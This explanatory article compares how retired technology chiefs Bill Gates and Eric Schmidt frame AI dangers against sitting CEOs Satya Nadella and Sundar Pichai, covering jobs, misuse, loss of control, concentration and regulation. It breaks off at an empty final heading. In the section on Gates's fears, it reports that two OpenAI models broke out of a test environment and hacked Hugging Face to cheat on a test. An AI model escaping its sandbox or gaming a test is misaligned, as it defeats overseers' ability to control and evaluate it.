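# Why retired technology chiefs frame AI risk differently from sitting CEOs

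## Who are the retired and the sitting chiefs, and how retired are they?

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and ran it for its first 25 years, said in August 2026 that dealing with AI's risks should be "the world's top priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft today, had spent that summer urging the AI industry to win the public's consent, which he called "earning the social permission" in a June interview summarised in Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*.

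At Google, too, the former chief describes the dangers of AI in starker terms than the current one. Eric Schmidt was chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Sundar Pichai has the job now. But neither Schmidt nor Gates has left as completely as the word "retired" suggests, which complicates the obvious explanation that chiefs can say what they think only after they leave office.

### Gates

Gates started Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975 and was chief executive until 2000, when Steve Ballmer took over. He then withdrew in stages. According to Microsoft (2020), he gave up his day-to-day role on 27 June 2008 to spend more time at his foundation, chaired the board until 4 February 2014, and left the board on 13 March 2020. The company gave philanthropy as the reason he left. Quartz adds that the board was then investigating reports of inappropriate behaviour by Gates with female employees, including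 an affair, so philanthropy may not be the whole explanation.

None of these departures ended Gates's work for Microsoft, and one of them increased it. When Nadella became chief executive in February 2014, Gates gave up the chair but took on a larger role as technology adviser. He said he would have over a third of his time free to meet product groups (Bekker, 2018, *Partners Liked Gates' New Role in 2014, And He's Still At It*). In his August 2026 essay on AI, Gates describes giving away his fortune as his full-time job since 2008 (Gates, 2026, *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*). The two statements are compatible if "full-time" is taken loosely, to mean his main work rather than his only work.

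In April 2024 Business Insider reported, based on interviews with current and former Microsoft executives, that Gates was advising Nadella on AI strategy, reviewing products and recruiting senior staff. According to Quartz's summary of the report, executives also credited him with brokering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, he had been courting since 2016. One executive said Microsoft's leaders sought his opinion before every major change.

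Microsoft disputed this. A spokesperson told Business Insider that Gates was "not at Microsoft and not involved here". *‘I Love Doing Product Reviews’* (Davis, 2025) compares this with Gates's own statement nine months later that Nadella brings him in for product reviews, which take up "maybe 15%" of his time. That would be about three-quarters of a day in a five-day week. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw made a narrower denial that is easier to defend, rejecting the picture of Gates "pulling strings" (Laptop Mag, *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train*).

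It is uncertain how much influence Gates has had at Microsoft, because the strongest claims come from unnamed executives who may have had reasons to exaggerate it. But it is hard to doubt that he had a role, since Microsoft announced it in 2020 and he has described it more than once. In a 2025 interview with GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he talked about brainstorming with Microsoft's product groups to make sure that the company "is in the lead", and gave AI for writing software and AI for discovering drugs as examples.

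Gates's relationship with Microsoft was under strain by 2026. In February, six months before the August essay, GeekWire reported that he was still advising the company. The article was about his apology to foundation staff for his past meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. (None of Epstein's victims has accused Gates of wrongdoing.) Weeks before its CEO Summit in May, Microsoft told Gates's team that it would be better if he stayed away, according to Business Today's *Bill Gates to not speak at Microsoft Summit?* (2026), though a spokesperson said the company had already invited him for the following year. How much Gates advised Microsoft between February and August is harder to establish.

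He also chairs the Gates Foundation and TerraPower, which develops nuclear reactors. In August he presented himself as an insider no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company. He does have no quarterly results to defend and no authority over Microsoft's staff. But by his own account, he had been helping Microsoft the year before to stay ahead in the technology he was now warning about.

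### Schmidt

Schmidt came from the software company Novell in 2001 to run Google, a young firm whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were still in their twenties. Page took the job back in April 2011, and Schmidt became executive chairman of Google and then, from 2015, of its new parent company, Alphabet. He stepped down as chairman in January 2018, left the board in June 2019, and stayed on as a technical adviser until 2020.

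Schmidt's formal break with Google therefore looks cleaner than Gates's break with Microsoft, but he has since gone back to running a company. In March 2025 he became chief executive of Relativity Space, which builds rockets. He is a sitting chief again, with customers to please and money to raise, so any caution that comes with being a chief executive should apply to him too. But he has no AI model to sell, so he keeps whatever freedom to speak about AI comes from having left the AI business.

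### The sitting chiefs and the laboratories

Nadella succeeded Ballmer as Microsoft's chief executive in February 2014. He still held the post in October 2026, when *Microsoft’s CEO is still haunted by staying silent in a meeting* (Fore, 2026) described his regret at keeping quiet in a meeting with Gates around 2008. Gates told GeekWire that he and Ballmer both recommended Nadella to the board, and in January 2025 he called his relationship with Nadella very close.

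Pichai joined Google in 2004, became its chief executive in 2015 while Schmidt was executive chairman, and also became chief executive of Alphabet in December 2019. Each retired chief was therefore in the company's leadership when his present-day counterpart took over. Both men in each pair know the same business, which makes the difference in their public warnings more interesting than it would be between strangers.

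Nadella and Pichai run large, diversified companies. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, Google sells advertising, and both would still have a business if progress in AI stopped tomorrow. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, which are frontier laboratories, organisations that train the most capable AI models. Those companies depend far more directly on what their models can do.

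Warnings about AI affect sitting chiefs' companies differently. In June 2026 Nadella complained that companies could not go on announcing that "all white-collar jobs are gone and this could even be a weapon" while asking for all the power they wanted. He meant OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build*, which also observed that both laboratories were preparing to sell shares to the public by claiming that their models would remake the economy. A forecast of upheaval can help a laboratory raise money because it implies that the product will be powerful. The same forecast is mostly a nuisance for Microsoft, which planned to spend a reported $190 billion on data centres and capacity in 2026 and needs towns to accept the data centres. Amodei has said that AI could wipe out a large number of entry-level office jobs. Averaging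 his views with Nadella's to describe "sitting chief executives" would produce a position that neither holds.

There are three groups to compare: retired chiefs, sitting chiefs of diversified companies, and sitting heads of frontier laboratories. These groups overlap. Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest backer, and Google owns a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, whose head reports to Pichai. Three weeks before Gates published his essay, co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in a restructuring that followed model delays and several departures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running and Hassabis became chair, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Hassabis is now nominally a retired chief too, but because he remains inside the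 company as chair, his case is a poor test of how leaving affects a person's candour.

### The risks in dispute

Misuse is one of four terms that come up repeatedly in what these people say. It means harm that people do with AI's help, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease. The worry is that AI gives a person of modest skill the abilities of an expert.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, has argued that developers understand less about their systems' inner workings as the systems grow more capable, and that sufficiently advanced ones could work against their makers. Gates cited him in an August interview with GeekWire.

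Job loss is the most familiar of the four. Earlier machines destroyed jobs, but new jobs appeared, usually ones that required human thought. People disagree about whether that can happen again when the machine does the thinking. Gates doubts it, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

Superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all mental work, is a level of ability and not itself a harm. It would make the other three more serious, loss of control most of all. Nadella linked superintelligence to control, as is usual, when he said in September that any superintelligence must stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*).

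The list isn't exhaustive. Gates also worries that people will come to depend emotionally on machines, which fits none of these headings.

### Framing and belief

Two people who agree that AI threatens jobs can still frame the risk very differently. A speaker's framing has four parts: which harm they put first, how urgent they say it is, whom they hold responsible, and what remedy they propose.

When discussing jobs, Gates focuses first on workers who lose their livelihoods. Nadella, in the remarks collected in Business Today's *'Create jobs, do not replace them'* (2026), focuses first on the trust the industry has lost by predicting such losses. They differ less on urgency than on responsibility and remedy. Gates calls the bad effects imminent, and Nadella says the trust has already gone. But Gates thinks companies are following market incentives that governments must change, and he wants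 a tax on AI use, while Nadella wants companies to reorganise jobs instead of cutting them.

In August, Gates made a claim about what people in the industry believe, which outsiders can't check as they can public statements. He said that those who understand the technology are "very worried" in private and tell one another to keep quiet because they are trying to raise money. He told Axios that he didn't really know anybody who was unconcerned, and told GeekWire that basically everyone he knew was worried except Elon Musk. This testimony is second-hand, and Gates's case for government action is stronger if the industry secretly agrees with him. But he is one of the few people in a position to hear such conversations, so his account deserves some weight, though not enough to establish what Nadella or Pichai thinks.

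If Gates is right, retired and sitting chiefs hold much the same beliefs and differ in what they will say aloud. But the gap in framing could have other causes. Being in office may shape the beliefs themselves, because someone who spends the week with customers who like the product will see a good deal of evidence that it is useful. Or Gates and Nadella may each be talking about what he can change. Nadella can change what Microsoft builds and how it treats the towns around its data centres. Neither man can pass a tax, but lobbying heads of government is now a large part of Gates's work.

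Two retired men are also a tiny and unusual sample. Both are American billionaires in their seventies who made their money in software, so age, wealth or temperament could explain whatever they have in common. They are in the comparison because they speak up. Ballmer, who ran Microsoft between Gates and Nadella, and Page, who ran Google between Schmidt and Pichai, have also left those jobs, but neither has a public profile on the dangers of AI comparable to Gates's. Counting them would make retirement look like a much weaker predictor of alarm.

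The timing also fits poorly with the simple explanation. Gates stopped being chief executive in 2000 and left the board in 2020, yet in 2025 he was still telling GeekWire that fierce competition in AI would be good for users. His formal position hardly changed between that interview and the August 2026 essay, but by his own account the technology did. He said AI had improved far faster than he expected, and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was now in some meaningful sense a better programmer than he was.

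## What do Gates and Schmidt say is dangerous, and what do they want done?

Gates set out his position in a long essay on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, on 26 August 2026, and has given interviews about it since. Schmidt has made his case mostly in talks, so his position is less detailed and harder to determine.

### What Gates fears

Gates lists three main risks in the essay, starting with job losses. During the Great Depression, US unemployment reached about 25%, then fell as demand and investment returned. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the essay, Gates writes that AI may not push unemployment that high, but he doesn't expect the jobs lost to AI to return when the economy recovers. Entry-level and mid-level workers are the most exposed, and most of the new jobs will require skills that take many years to learn. He expects robots to start competing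 for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade.

Gates says competition drives automation. Once one company automates and uses the savings to cut prices, its rivals have to follow, and if established firms won't, start-ups will. He says the biggest change comes when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because the company no longer needs a person to check the work.

The losses so far are small. Gates cites a fall in employment among young workers in the jobs most open to automation, with no such fall among their older colleagues. In late September he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*. Both can be true, since total employment can grow while beginners struggle to get hired. But his forecast rests much more on an argument about what AI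 will soon be able to do than on jobs already lost. Even so, he said he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market, as Axios reported in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

Another danger is misuse. Instructions for making weapons were online long before AI was, but AI makes it easier to act on them. Gates says the smartest cybersecurity experts he knows are scared about the next few years, because attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can repair weaknesses. A model that helps a software maker find and fix a flaw can also help a thief find it. Similarly, in biology, AI will help researchers develop drugs and vaccines, but it will also make it easier to design a deadly disease. Gates writes that the good abilities are "hard to separate from the dangerous ones", as quoted in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for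 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026).

He worries about governments as well as criminals. Autonomous weapons would let governments kill without a person taking part in the decision, and AI would make it cheaper for them to monitor and manipulate public opinion.

The last of the main risks Gates describes is to children. He had few friends as a boy and learned to get on with people through hard work and a lot of help from his mother. He doubts he would have made the effort if he'd had an AI companion that was always available and never got angry with him. He has less evidence for this risk than for the others. He cites a preliminary study in which people who used AI more were weaker at critical thinking, but the correlation may only mean that weaker thinkers use AI more.

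Gates puts loss of control under the same heading as misuse and writes that AI systems already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend. He gives no example, but Pringle does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

In the interviews he gave a month later, Gates put misuse first. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he told the television programme *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause "a billion deaths", and told Klein that it could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions. Both claims describe what AI makes possible, without estimating how likely it is. The setting may partly explain the change of order. The essay is about fairness, so it centres on the accounting worker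 who loses a job to a bot, whereas someone asked about danger in an interview will talk about terrorists.

He supports the claim about cyberattacks better than the one about disease. He told Klein that models now find security bugs in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years. Outsiders can confirm that by looking at the bugs. On disease, he said that small groups with the latest AI tools can now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before. That is harder to check, and someone would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory and spread it to use it as a weapon.

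### How soon, and how bad

Gates told Axios in August that on the present course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". His reasoning is that people in the AI industry are now going past points at which they used to say they would stop and think hard. He listed five for GeekWire and said the industry was in the process of crossing them all: making bioweapons easier to build, making cyberattacks easier to launch, building machines that people come to depend on emotionally, wiping out large numbers of jobs, and losing control of the technology.

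Gates has been least consistent about loss of control. In August he told GeekWire that he had thought it was many years off, but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. In late September he said that AI could not yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. In October he said the danger of AI getting out of control was years away and called "bad people" the immediate concern, according to AFP's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026).

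These statements are consistent if Gates is talking about two different things. Models already do things their developers didn't intend, as OpenAI's did in July, but the developers can still stop them and try to correct the fault. Gates may think that only unintended behavior that developers can't correct is years away. Even so, in August he presented loss of control as part of what had alarmed him, and by October he was contrasting it with the urgent problem. He seems to have become less alarmed about it, or at least more careful.

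Gates has only become more definite about cyberattacks. Bragg (2026) reports in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* that on 3 December he said he would be stunned if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news. He also thinks the world is coming to rely on AI to protect its banks and electricity grids. That makes an "off switch" less useful than it sounds, because shutting down the AI could cut the power to hospitals. In September he had objected to kill switches for a different reason, that they do little about misuse. To stop a terrorist, the authorities need records of what people are doing with the models.

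Gates still sees good uses for AI. He told GeekWire about sitting up at three in the morning to learn about sodium batteries from a chatbot. In the essay he praises Viz.ai, software that nearly 2,000 US hospitals use to look for strokes in medical scans. He expects that farmers in poor countries will soon get better advice about weather, seeds and disease than the richest farmers get today. He also thinks AI can help families with the paperwork for health insurance and food aid.

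He expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, because doctors and teachers are so scarce there, and he expects the job losses to hit rich countries first. So his "net negative" seems to be mainly a forecast about countries like the United States, one he thinks governments can still change. He even told Klein that Anthropic had set the safety filters on its strongest models too high, so people who ask about cancer end up with a weaker model. This happens because, as he says in the essay, nobody can yet separate the useful ability from the dangerous one.

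### What Gates wants governments to do

Gates thinks the remedies are a job for governments. He welcomes proposals from AI companies but writes that in a democracy it isn't their role to make these decisions. He also told Axios that neither US party was being thoughtful about AI.

His highest priority is new institutions. A labour ministry may understand the job market but not the safety risks, and a competition regulator may understand market power but not what AI does to teenagers. He wants each country to have a body that can set priorities across departments. He points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government went through its largest reorganisation since the Second World War to improve one function, national security, whereas AI affects a dozen or more.

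He also wants an international organisation that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. It would need inspectors because countries have reasons to cheat, and common rules because a model made in one country can do harm in another. He thinks the countries that host the leading developers should start meeting now, and that the United States and China will have to cooperate to some degree. He estimates that building all this will take years, which is a problem given that he calls the dangers imminent. He also admits that governments move slowly, if at all.

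His proposal for dangerous models could take effect sooner. He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, because a person would need that ability to engineer a disease. The rule would cover both free and commercial models, and companies couldn't escape it by copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He told The New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems.

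In August, the United States had a voluntary testing scheme. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out making this a licensing requirement. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates said. He wanted to know what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

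Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the difficult case. Gates told Klein that users can switch off the monitoring on these models. He suggested that they could stay free and customisable but would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. This would greatly change what "open" means, because much of the appeal of an open model is that its owner can run it on a private machine. It would also have no effect on copies already downloaded, unless governments could find the machines running them.

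Gates proposes a category he calls "Human Reserved", meaning work that society leaves to people even when machines could do it. He compares it to a nature reserve, land that people could build on but choose not to. Some work would be reserved permanently, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease, which a robot could do but, he thinks, shouldn't. Other protections would be temporary, for workers who can't realistically start again, such as a 55-year-old who has spent their career in construction.

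He has tried to estimate how many jobs this could save. He told Axios that in "a very extreme form", 40% of jobs might be reserved at first, and that he couldn't get the figure any higher, so most jobs would still be open to competition from machines. He reached the figure partly by talking the problem through with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and by assuming shorter working days and earlier retirement. He also has no answer yet to practical questions such as who decides which jobs qualify and what happens to trade when another country lets robots do the same work.

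The token tax is meant to slow the replacement of all other workers. A US employer pays payroll tax on a person's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately, so the tax system favours robots. Gates would tax robots and AI use, spend the money on retraining and a stronger safety net, and exempt purely beneficial uses such as making medicine cheaper.

Gates claims only that the tax would slow the rush away from human labour "a little", and his own example suggests he is right to be modest. If a worker earns $20 an hour and a robot costs $10 an hour, the tax would have to roughly double the robot's cost to remove the employer's incentive to switch. Gates accepts economists' objection that such a tax is inefficient, but replies that a society growing rich from AI can afford some inefficiency to keep people in work.

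All of these proposals assume that AI will keep advancing quickly. Gates writes that he "would likely support" a credible plan for slowing AI down globally, but he doesn't think that will happen. Most people in the industry tell him they might slow down if everyone else did, so each is waiting for the others.

By October he was planning to go beyond essays and interviews. Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had consulted AI executives and safety advocates, including Amodei, and was considering putting a large amount of his resources into a campaign. Olson expected the campaign to put him in conflict with the Trump administration, which prefers a voluntary safety pact with the industry.

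### What Schmidt fears, and what he wants built

In 2025 Schmidt complained that people underrated AI. That April he gave a TED talk, which the organisers titled "The AI revolution is underhyped". The same month he described what he called the San Francisco consensus, a belief common among people who build AI that it would match the best human experts within three to five years and outdo all of humanity combined within about six. The short timetable depends on self-improvement, with AI systems doing more and more of the work of building better ones. Schmidt presented this as the group's view, though he plainly took it seriously.

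In the TED talk, Schmidt explained why self-improvement would make rivalry between states dangerous. If the leading country's AI were speeding up its own development, even a six-month lead on the way to superintelligence would grow, and the country behind would never catch up. That country might then decide to steal the leader's technology, sabotage it or, in the end, bomb the data centre. Schmidt had co-written a paper on this kind of conflict, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the month before.

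Schmidt worries about misuse too, which he usually calls proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who shouldn't have them. At a conference in London in October 2025, he warned that hackers can remove the safeguards from AI models, including those that companies keep private.

Much of what Schmidt wants done is construction. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2025 that data centres would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. He wanted energy from every kind of source, and quickly. He has since warned again of a vast shortage of electricity caused by AI, according to the Ukrainian news report *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* (ZN.UA).

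By 2026 Schmidt thought the United States was losing its lead. In May he spoke at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he has chaired. He said that he and others had worked very hard to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was now starting to fail. Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, using software to get around its limits. A year earlier he had estimated that China was one to two years behind, but he now put the gap at less than six months, which he compared to nanoseconds, according to *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

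This seems to conflict with his TED talk, in which he said a six-month lead could decide everything. The two views are compatible if he thinks AI is not yet improving itself fast enough for a lead to widen. A six-month gap would then matter little today but could matter a great deal later, which would make the next few years the dangerous ones.

His most recent remarks are softer than that reasoning would suggest. In San Francisco on 22 October 2026 he again put the gap at about six months and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, because they are cheaper and China is quick to put AI to use. But he also said that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two should talk and cooperate. These remarks come from *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in an American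 who says such things. The report is also very short, so it may have left out harsher remarks. Still, in May he said he liked the United States having a real competitor, so the friendlier tone isn't out of character. Schmidt wants his country to stay ahead of China, but he doesn't appear to want a confrontation.

### Where the two men differ

Gates and Schmidt both dislike the present state of open models, but for different reasons. Gates objects that anyone can switch off the monitoring. Schmidt said in May that he didn't like China's promotion of open models because they are largely outside American control, or anyone's. If Schmidt is right that most of the world will use Chinese models, an American law on monitoring would cover only part of the AI that a terrorist could use. Covering the rest would require China's agreement, which is one reason to take Gates's proposed international body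 seriously even though its chances are slim.

Gates and Schmidt differ more on jobs. Gates names paralegal work among the first jobs at risk. In the TED talk, Schmidt made light of the idea that AI would eliminate lawyers, saying they would just bring more sophisticated lawsuits. He also argued that countries with few children will need the extra productivity. Gates is mainly concerned with who gets the money from a more productive economy, and he expects the gains to go to a small group unless governments step in. Schmidt talks more often about which country gets there first.

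Schmidt said in the TED talk that stopping AI development doesn't work in a globally competitive market, and he wanted guardrails instead. Gates doesn't expect a slowdown either, but he would probably welcome one. Schmidt has a reason to oppose any pause that China didn't join, because he fears falling behind.

Gates and Schmidt's clearest practical disagreement is over how much AI the United States should try to run. Gates would tax its use, and he notes in his essay that local communities are already worried about the energy and water that data centres need. Schmidt wants more power stations so that companies can build more data centres. Although Schmidt has retired from Google, he is closer on this question to Nadella, who needs towns to accept Microsoft's data centres, than to Gates.

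## What do Nadella, Pichai and other sitting chiefs say about the same dangers?

Nadella thinks AI companies need the public's consent, including that of the towns around Microsoft's data centres, and much of what he said about the dangers of AI in the summer of 2026 concerned the risk of losing it. Pichai's view is less clear. He has called the underlying risk of a catastrophe "pretty high", but he tends to say such things calmly, in the middle of long interviews, and to follow them with reasons for optimism.

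### Nadella on runaway AI and the AGI milestone

In February 2023, the week Microsoft unveiled a chatbot version of its Bing search engine, *CBS Mornings* asked Nadella about runaway AI, which could become more intelligent than people and dominate them. "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," he said (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft's CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a 'utopia'*). To prevent it, he said, companies should start by using powerful models where people "unambiguously, unquestionably, are in charge", meaning work that people already understand and can take over if something goes wrong. When CBS asked whether AI was leading to a better future or a bleaker one, he answered "utopia". A month earlier, Altman had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

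Nadella's rule works well for software that drafts letters but is harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Someone who looks only at an agent's finished work isn't in charge of the steps that led to it.

His view of jobs in 2023 relied on the same assumption, that somebody would still have to read, edit and approve whatever the AI wrote. He therefore expected existing jobs to become more satisfying and new ones to appear. By June 2026 he was more guarded, telling The Wall Street Journal that the change would involve "a lot of displacement, but there is a path", as Fox Business reported. Gates has also become more guarded about jobs, and his view has changed much more.

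Nadella has been more consistent in his doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that roughly matches a person across the range of mental work. Many people in the industry treat AGI as a milestone after which everything changes. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it in February 2025, Nadella objected to the definition because mental work isn't a fixed list of tasks. "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work," he said. If an AI sorted his email, he would have new work to do, such as reviewing the three drafts it flagged for him.

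Later that year Patel pressed him on a scenario in which a human-level model could learn on the job and its copies, working in every kind of office, could pool what they learned. The company that owned it might then pull ahead of everyone else in something like an intelligence explosion. Nadella agreed that the competition would be over if one model were used everywhere, had access to all the data and kept learning, but he didn't expect that to happen. Programmers already use several competing models, and he compared AI to databases, where no single product has taken over because different products suit different jobs.

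These doubts help explain why he says so little about loss of control. Someone who expects many rival systems, rather than one that outruns humanity, will be more interested in who profits from them than in whether people can still correct them. But his argument relies heavily on the comparison with databases. A database doesn't help to design its successor, and Hassabis said in May 2026 that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on AI that speeds up its own development, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

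At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nadella's main worry was that AI would change too little. He told Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, that if people talked only about technology companies, it would be a telltale sign of a bubble, because the benefits should be showing up everywhere else. Those benefits were mostly not showing up, and *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge* (Angelo, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of chief executives said they had got nothing out of AI.

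Nadella's remedy was to redesign work around AI. In most companies information moves up slowly through departments, and he thinks AI can flatten that structure. He compared the change to the 1980s, when computers created a whole class of office work. He said large companies that failed to adapt would "get schooled by someone small". This is a real danger for Microsoft's customers and for anyone who has invested in data centres, but it is very different from the dangers that worry Gates's cybersecurity experts.

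### Social permission

Nadella uses "social permission" to mean the public consent that AI companies must earn to keep using energy, capital and data. Mining companies call a similar idea a "social licence to operate". A company can hold every legal permit and still be unable to build because the neighbours object and politicians listen to them.

By December 2025, Nadella was using the phrase "social permission" about electricity. In an interview with Mathias Döpfner, whose company owns POLITICO, he said the industry had to "earn the social permission to consume energy, because we're doing good in the world". He played down AI's immediate effect on power consumption but admitted that data centres were putting a lot of pressure on the grid, according to a POLITICO report that meetrajeshwar reposted as *Microsoft's Nadella* (2025).

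By the following summer he had extended the idea to jobs and the distribution of wealth. He complained to The Wall Street Journal about companies that announce the end of white-collar work and then ask for all the power. Part of his point was that a company that tells people its product will take their jobs gives them a reason to oppose its next data centre. On a podcast in July he went further and sided with the public. He said students were booing graduation speakers who mentioned AI because people no longer believed the industry, "and rightfully so". Business Today reported that he wanted any town with a data centre to see the benefit in its tax base, schools, water use and electricity prices.

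He had good reason to worry. In a Reuters poll that June, only 33% of Americans thought the rapid construction of data centres was mostly a good thing, and 77% worried that it would raise their electricity bills (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*).

This approach has strong advantages. A company can start paying its way in a town right away, without waiting for a legislature, and residents can check their own bills to see whether it has. Gates estimates that his new institutions would take years to build. Nadella also thinks talk won't be enough to win people over and the industry will have to "walk the walk".

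But people give or refuse consent according to what they can see. A town may be delighted with a data centre that brings better schools and cheaper electricity, but it will be no safer from a disease that someone engineers with a model running inside. Social permission is a good way to judge whether AI companies treat their neighbours fairly, but it reveals little about whether they are running a small risk of a very large disaster.

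### A few models that eat everything

On 14 June 2026 Nadella published an essay on X called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. He warned that companies in every industry could give up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He compared this to the first phase of globalisation, when national income looked healthy while outsourcing emptied industrial regions. If AI did the same to whole industries, he wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

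In a blog post a month later, he explained how this could happen. He argued that companies using AI models from OpenAI or Anthropic are "paying twice". They pay for the computing, and they also hand over knowledge through the prompts their staff write, the tools their agents use and especially the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong. Suppose an insurer's best claims assessors spend a year correcting a model. If the laboratory can learn from those corrections, it gains much of the assessors' expertise, and could sell it to the insurer's rivals or use it to compete with the insurer. How far this happens depends partly on what the contract lets the laboratory keep.

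Nadella wants companies to keep control of their data, build private systems that learn from it, and switch between AI suppliers based on price and ability. He calls the in-house AI that a company builds up this way "token capital", alongside its human capital.

The Miami Herald observes that Nadella's warning is about concentration, not capability. A model could be perfectly obedient, refuse every request for help with a weapon, and still cause the harm he describes. So he mostly has a different danger in mind than Gates does, rather than a milder estimate of the same one.

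In 2025 he told Patel that one model was unlikely to dominate, but by June 2026 he was warning that a few might. Perhaps he thinks customers can still prevent this by insisting on a choice, or perhaps the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic changed his mind.

Several commentators noticed how well the argument suits Microsoft. Nolan points out that the company sells the private cloud systems and switching software that Nadella recommends. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, calls Nadella's message "both reassurance and strategy", because it gives Microsoft control of the layer through which AI reaches other businesses. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, made a similar case against the laboratories that July, and Palantir also sells software that lets customers use any model without exposing their data.

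Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nadella was criticising companies whose success would make Microsoft money. The Next Web argues that Microsoft gains either way as long as no single laboratory dominates the market.

Nadella's warning could be correct even though it is convenient. Lockwood, who annotated the essay on his website, has a more damaging objection: "This is not how capitalism works". If renting a laboratory's model is the cheapest choice for each company, most will rent it, whatever that does to their industry in the long run. Nadella leaves the remedy to customers, the same companies that have an incentive to rent.

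### Pichai on the chance of catastrophe

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai for his "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no number but made an argument, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*.

Pichai argued that a large organisation can achieve almost anything once everyone in it is working towards the same goal, but that it is very hard to organise all of humanity that way. He thought a high chance of doom might do it, because "at some point, all of humanity is aligned" on preventing it, and people then make more progress against it. He called this "self-modulating", meaning that the greater the danger, the greater the effort to reduce it. So he was optimistic, even though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

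There are precedents, such as the agreement between governments to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But governments had time to measure that damage and act on it, and they may have less time with AI. Someone could release an engineered disease before most people knew that AI had made it possible.

People can also agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on who should stop first. Some people tell Gates they might slow down if everyone else did. They could all share Pichai's view of the risk and still carry on.

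The argument also depends on people knowing how high the risk is, and the people best placed to tell them work in the laboratories. If Gates is right that insiders urge one another to keep quiet, they are weakening the reaction that Pichai is counting on. Pichai seems to see the need for openness. In *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), a May interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, he said that he and Hassabis thought it important for people at the frontier to say so if they believed AGI was near.

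The hosts also asked him about AI that improves itself. He said that the industry wasn't there yet, and that such AI would have "a lot of implications". He also said that a responsible laboratory approaching that point would consult widely with outsiders, and that "we all have to avoid race conditions". This is a fairly serious statement about loss of control, but he didn't say whom the laboratories would consult or what would make them stop racing.

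Pichai's tone has changed. In November 2023 he said that people would have to work hard to harness AI, but that the same was true of every earlier technology, including those of the industrial revolution (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2023, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella sets record straight on AI in Biden summit*). In May 2026 he told *Hard Fork* that the shift was "of a scale unlike anything we've seen before".

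His timetable has moved less. He told Fridman that AGI would probably arrive slightly after 2030, but that its consequences, good and bad, mattered more than the label. He expected people to be dealing with those consequences "in a big way" by then. In May 2026 he mentioned three to five years as a rough figure from industry conversations, according to PPC Land (2026), and told *Hard Fork* that recent progress made him lean towards the nearer end of the possible range. He worries that people will hear "ten years" and decide they needn't prepare, when systems will be far more powerful in just three.

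### Pichai on jobs and regulation

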